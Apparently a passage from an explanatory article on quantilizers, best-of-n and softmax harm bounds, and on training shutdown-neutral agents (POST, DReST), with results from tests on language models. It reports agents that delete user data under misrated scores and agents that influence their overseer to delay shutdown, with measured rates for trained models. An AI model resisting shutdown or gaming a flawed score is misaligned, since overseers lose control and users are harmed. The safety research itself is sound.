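| q = 0.3 | 0.33% | 99.67% | 0% | 9.97 |
| q = 0.1 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 9.90 |
| q = 0.01 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 9.00 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

### Why the harm is limited

The probabilities of the actions a quantilizer keeps add up to q, so it divides each of them by q to make them add up to 1. It drops all the other actions, and may keep only part of the probability of an action at the cut-off. No action a can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

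P(a) ≤ base(a) / q.

Let c(a) be the harm that action a causes, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ base(a)c(a).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. In the example, the agent with q = 0.1 deletes data exactly ten times as often as the programmers do.

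MIRI reports that no other strategy with the same guarantee has a higher expected score. To do better, an agent would have to make some action more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. If that action were the only harmful one, the expected harm would exceed the limit.

The limit also covers indirect harm. An agent that only needs a good enough result might build a maximiser to get it. If people would build one once in a billion times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would build one at most once in 100 million.

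### Quantilizers, softmax and best-of-n

The logit rule doesn't have this limit. Language-model developers often train a model to maximise a reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model, as described in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026). With the usual penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the ideal result multiplies each base probability by exp(λ × reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The logit rule is the special case where the base distribution is uniform.

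Another common method, best-of-n, draws n answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. If u is an answer's rank in the base distribution, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, best-of-n multiplies the answer's probability by nuⁿ⁻¹, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). This factor is at most n, so best-of-ten has the same tenfold limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

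The next table shows how often each method deletes the data when the agent mistakenly rates deletion at 11 or, in a larger mistake, at 20. Both softmax rows use the earlier factor of 4 per point.

| | Deletion rated 11 | Deletion rated 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 76% | nearly 100% |
| Softmax relative to the base distribution | 0.8% | 99.95% |
| Best of ten | 1% | 1% |
| Quantilizer (q = 0.1) | 1% | 1% |

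Starting from the base distribution protects the softmax agent against the small mistake but not the large one. Quantilizers and best-of-n use only the ranking of the scores, so how far the agent overrates the top action doesn't affect them.

They can still select too hard. In the coding example, the average true value rises until q is about 0.3 and then falls. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports more generally that selecting harder on a score eventually lowers the true value if extreme errors in the score are common enough compared with extreme true values. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same danger in best-of-n with a large n, and tries to avoid it by lowering the scores of atypical answers.

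*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly concludes that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect score causes a catastrophe, unless specifying the score took an astronomical amount of information. An agent with sufficiently limited abilities can use the same kind of score to improve on the status quo.

### What the limit doesn't cover

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If people would cause a disaster once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause one as often as once in 10,000. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and the theory of quantilizers doesn't specify a source.

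The derivation also assumes that harm is never negative, so hidden benefits can't cancel hidden harms. Suppose half of people's ordinary actions have a hidden harm of 100 and the other half have a hidden benefit of 100, so the average harm is zero. If the harmful actions have slightly higher scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always picks a harmful one, causing a harm of 100.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when the guarantee holds. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the score can underrate an action by only a limited amount. If the limit is instead on how much the score can overrate an action, either pure imitation or pure maximising gives a better guarantee. With no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

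Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the score was misleading. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but was scored on leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than the maximiser on the true goal, but they rarely did better than plain imitation. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation at hopping, while quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

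Repeated use can also defeat the limit. Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions between two options, people choose each option half the time, and one particular sequence of choices causes a disaster. People would follow that sequence about once in a million attempts (1 in 2²⁰). An agent with q = 0.5 that scores the wrong option higher each time would always follow it. Each decision only doubles the probability of an option, as the limit allows, but 20 doublings multiply the probability of the sequence by about a million. A language model that quantilized each token separately would have the same problem within a few dozen tokens.

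A designer could instead quantilize whole plans. This restores the limit of 2, but the agent then just draws from the better half of all 20-step plans. The problem also disappears if the harm from each decision doesn't depend on the others, because the total harm is then at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses a similar independence assumption to extend quantilizers to long tasks, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy. A disaster that needs several steps, each harmless by itself, would violate the assumption.

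Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says limited optimisation of this kind is unlikely to be cost-effective, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and not just the dangerous part. This could make the agent less useful, since the formula caps the probability of brilliant actions as well as harmful ones. If one programmer in a million would find a much faster algorithm, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 finds it at most ten times in a million. Quantilizers are therefore better suited to tasks that people already do fairly well than to tasks they almost never manage.

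### Agents that don't mind when they stop

An agent that can achieve more by running longer has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) try to remove this reason by training agents to be neutral about how long they run.

A trajectory is everything that happens from the start of an agent's run until its shutdown. Thornley and colleagues want agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). Such an agent can prefer one short run to another, but it has no preference between a short run and a long one.

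In behavioural terms, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 on a short run, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect a coin worth either 1 or 4 on a long run. An agent with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) would choose at random between the short run with the coin worth 2 and the long run with the coin worth 4. It would never choose the long run with the coin worth 1.

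The training method is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). It works like this:

1. The agent does the same task many times in a row, with no way to see or remember how long its earlier runs were.
2. After each run, the training program divides the value of the coins the agent collected by the most it could have collected on a run of that length.
3. The program multiplies the result by a factor that gets smaller the more often the agent has already chosen that length.

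The reward for a coin of value c is

b^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where b is a constant between 0 and 1, i is the number of the current run, N is how many earlier runs had the same length, k is the number of lengths available and m is the most the agent could have collected at that length.

In the coin example, the best choice at either length has c/m = 1, so the long run's larger coin gives it no advantage. If b = 0.9 and k = 2, the first run earns 1. The second earns 0.95 (0.9^0.5) if it has the same length as the first and 1.05 (0.9^(−0.5)) if it has the other length. Over 32 runs, an agent that always chose the same length would earn a total of 15.9, while one that chose each length with equal probability would earn an average total of 32.7. Strict alternation would reduce repetition further, but the agent can't alternate because it doesn't know what it did last time.

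Thornley and colleagues prove that the best possible policy under this reward gets the maximum on two measures. The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 bit for an even split between two lengths. The usefulness score is the average share of the coins available at the chosen length that the agent collects. An agent that split its runs evenly and always took the best coin would score 1 on both. If it instead took the coin worth 1 on half its long runs, its usefulness score would fall to 0.81.

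### Why wouldn't the agent resist shutdown at random?

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent trained to choose its running time at random would not resist shutdown at random after deployment. In training, each choice leads to a run of known length, but in deployment an action only changes the probabilities of running for a short or a long time. They argue that a competent agent that satisfies POST will not give anything up to shift those probabilities, a condition they call neutrality.

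*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an agent that can either leave its human overseer alone or influence the overseer's decision about when to shut it down.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Coins if early | Coins if late | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the overseer alone | 90% | 21 | 46 | 23.5 |
| Influence the overseer | 25% | 8 | 30 | 24.5 |

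An agent that maximises its average number of coins would influence the overseer, because doing so raises that average by 1. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each running time. Influencing the overseer would leave it with 8 coins instead of 21 if shutdown comes early, and 30 instead of 46 if it comes late, so it doesn't. It acts as if it couldn't change the chance of shutdown.

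This argument works only if the agent has to give something up to resist shutdown. If it can delay shutdown without giving anything up, neutrality gives it no reason not to, and it would accept a delay that earned it more coins however long it runs. A POST agent might also start other programs that are not neutral about how long they run, if that helped the agent however long it runs itself.

### Testing the idea on language models

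Cullen and colleagues used DReST to train two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the 2,048 training prompts offered four options: the best and worst short runs and the best and worst long runs. They then tested the models on 500 new prompts of the same kind and on 500 where the model could influence when shutdown happened. In the second set, influencing shutdown always raised the average score but lowered the score at each running time, as in the overseer example. The researchers read the probability of each option directly from the model instead of sampling answers.

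| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Neutrality score | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The training taught the models to randomise between running times almost perfectly, and they still nearly always chose the best option for each. It also roughly halved their probability of influencing shutdown, although none of the training prompts had given them that choice.

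A fully neutral agent would never have influenced shutdown in this test. If the trained Qwen model sampled its answers with these probabilities on ten different prompts, it would have a 97% chance of influencing shutdown at least once. An engineer could nearly eliminate that chance by making the model always take its most likely option. But the model would then also choose deterministically between short and long runs, which counts as a preference under the researchers' definition.

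Cullen and colleagues also ran three control tests of 200 prompts each. Qwen followed the intended pattern. It favoured influencing shutdown when that improved its score at every running time, was close to indifferent when influence left its scores unchanged, and weakly avoided it when it lowered them all. Llama overgeneralised and was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every running time. It may have learned to avoid options that influence shutdown rather than to ignore its chances of shutdown. An overseer might welcome this reluctance, but the theory doesn't predict it, so it is hard to say when it would continue.

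The researchers also trained agents to collect coins in mazes no larger than five squares by five. The DReST agents did worse than conventionally trained agents in the training mazes, but their usefulness scores were more than 10% higher in new mazes. Cullen and colleagues suggest that randomising stopped the DReST agents from memorising particular solutions.

All these tests are far simpler than the work agents do now. The language models answered multiple-choice questions and had no opportunity to resist shutdown, for example by copying themselves to another server. Cullen and colleagues intend POST as a failsafe for agents whose other goals turn out wrong, and acknowledge that training agents to have it reliably may be as hard as training them to have the right goals. But they think it may be easier, because a training program can measure the length of a run exactly.

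### Thorstad's objection

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that neutral agents give up too much. It compares them to someone who reasons that they would be better off having kept their tax money whether or not they go to jail for evasion. That person ignores that paying the tax makes jail less likely. A neutral agent similarly ignores that it could give itself more time to do something valuable.

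If a short run collects 2 coins and a long run collects 4, an agent that always runs long gets 4, while one that picks either length with equal probability averages 3. Both have a usefulness score of 1, because the score compares each run only with others of the same length. If the long run were worth 400, the second agent would average 201 instead of 400. Thorstad points out that this loss can grow without limit. An agent that chooses evenly between two lengths never loses more than half of the best result, but one that chooses evenly among ten could lose up to 90%.

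Cullen and colleagues accept that their usefulness score differs from ordinary usefulness. They cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, because they pursue their goals as an ordinary agent would if it were certain it couldn't affect its own shutdown. Designers can also train them to prefer finishing tasks early. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this but have not yet done so.

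The loss could also be smaller than in Thorstad's example, because the theory requires only some randomness, not an even split. An agent that chose the longer run 90% of the time would average 3.8 coins instead of 3, and would still lack a preference by the researchers' definition.

That doesn't help when the agent has to give something up to get more time. Suppose an agent's rented server is about to expire, and it could renew the rental by pausing its work for a minute. A neutral agent would keep working and let the server shut down, even if its users wanted it to continue for another week. The users would have to renew the server themselves. This drawback may be acceptable in an agent that could otherwise cause a disaster, but Thorstad doubts that existing arguments show such agents are likely enough to justify it.

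### Does random choice show a lack of preference?

The softmax coding agent from the first section assigns a much higher value to a clean fix than to deleting the user's data, but it very occasionally deletes the data anyway. The behavioural definition therefore counts it as having no preference between the two.

Cullen and colleagues defend the definition with an example about people. If someone chooses A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, they seem to have no preference, since otherwise they would be deliberately choosing the worse option 30% of the time. But the person might be choosing B by mistake. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) assumes that people choose the option they prefer more often than not, so a 70/30 split would reveal a preference for A. *Time will tell* (2018) describes a model from psychology in which a person with fixed preferences accumulates noisy evidence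 until it favours one option strongly enough. That person's choices also vary randomly, and their response times can help an observer recover the preferences.

The difference affects whether the agent resists shutdown. Suppose a logit agent with λ = 0.2 wants as many coins as possible. Offered 2 coins for a short run or 4 for a long one, it chooses the long run 60% of the time, for a neutrality score of 0.97. Its choices are random because it responds weakly to payoffs, not because it is neutral about shutdown. In the overseer example, it would influence the overseer 55% of the time, because that earns 1 more coin on average, and it would do so more often if its precision were higher.

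The trained language models don't behave like this agent. They almost never chose the worst option for a given running time, so their choices depended strongly on scores, but they split almost evenly between running times. A single value of λ can't easily explain both. The shutdown test also suggests that added noise isn't the only explanation. Extra noise would have moved the probability of influencing shutdown towards 0.5, but Qwen's fell from 0.62 to 0.30 and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. However, noise alone could explain the result of an earlier test with a smaller Llama model, in which DReST reduced the rate of influencing a human overseer from 91% to 47%.

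The most striking result is that the share of prompts where influencing shutdown was Qwen's most likely choice fell from 0.59 to 0.01. This result depends on the rival definition of preference, which treats the option a model chooses most often as the one it prefers. By the researchers' own definition, a model that influences shutdown 30% of the time has no preference about whether to do so, but a neutral agent should never influence it.
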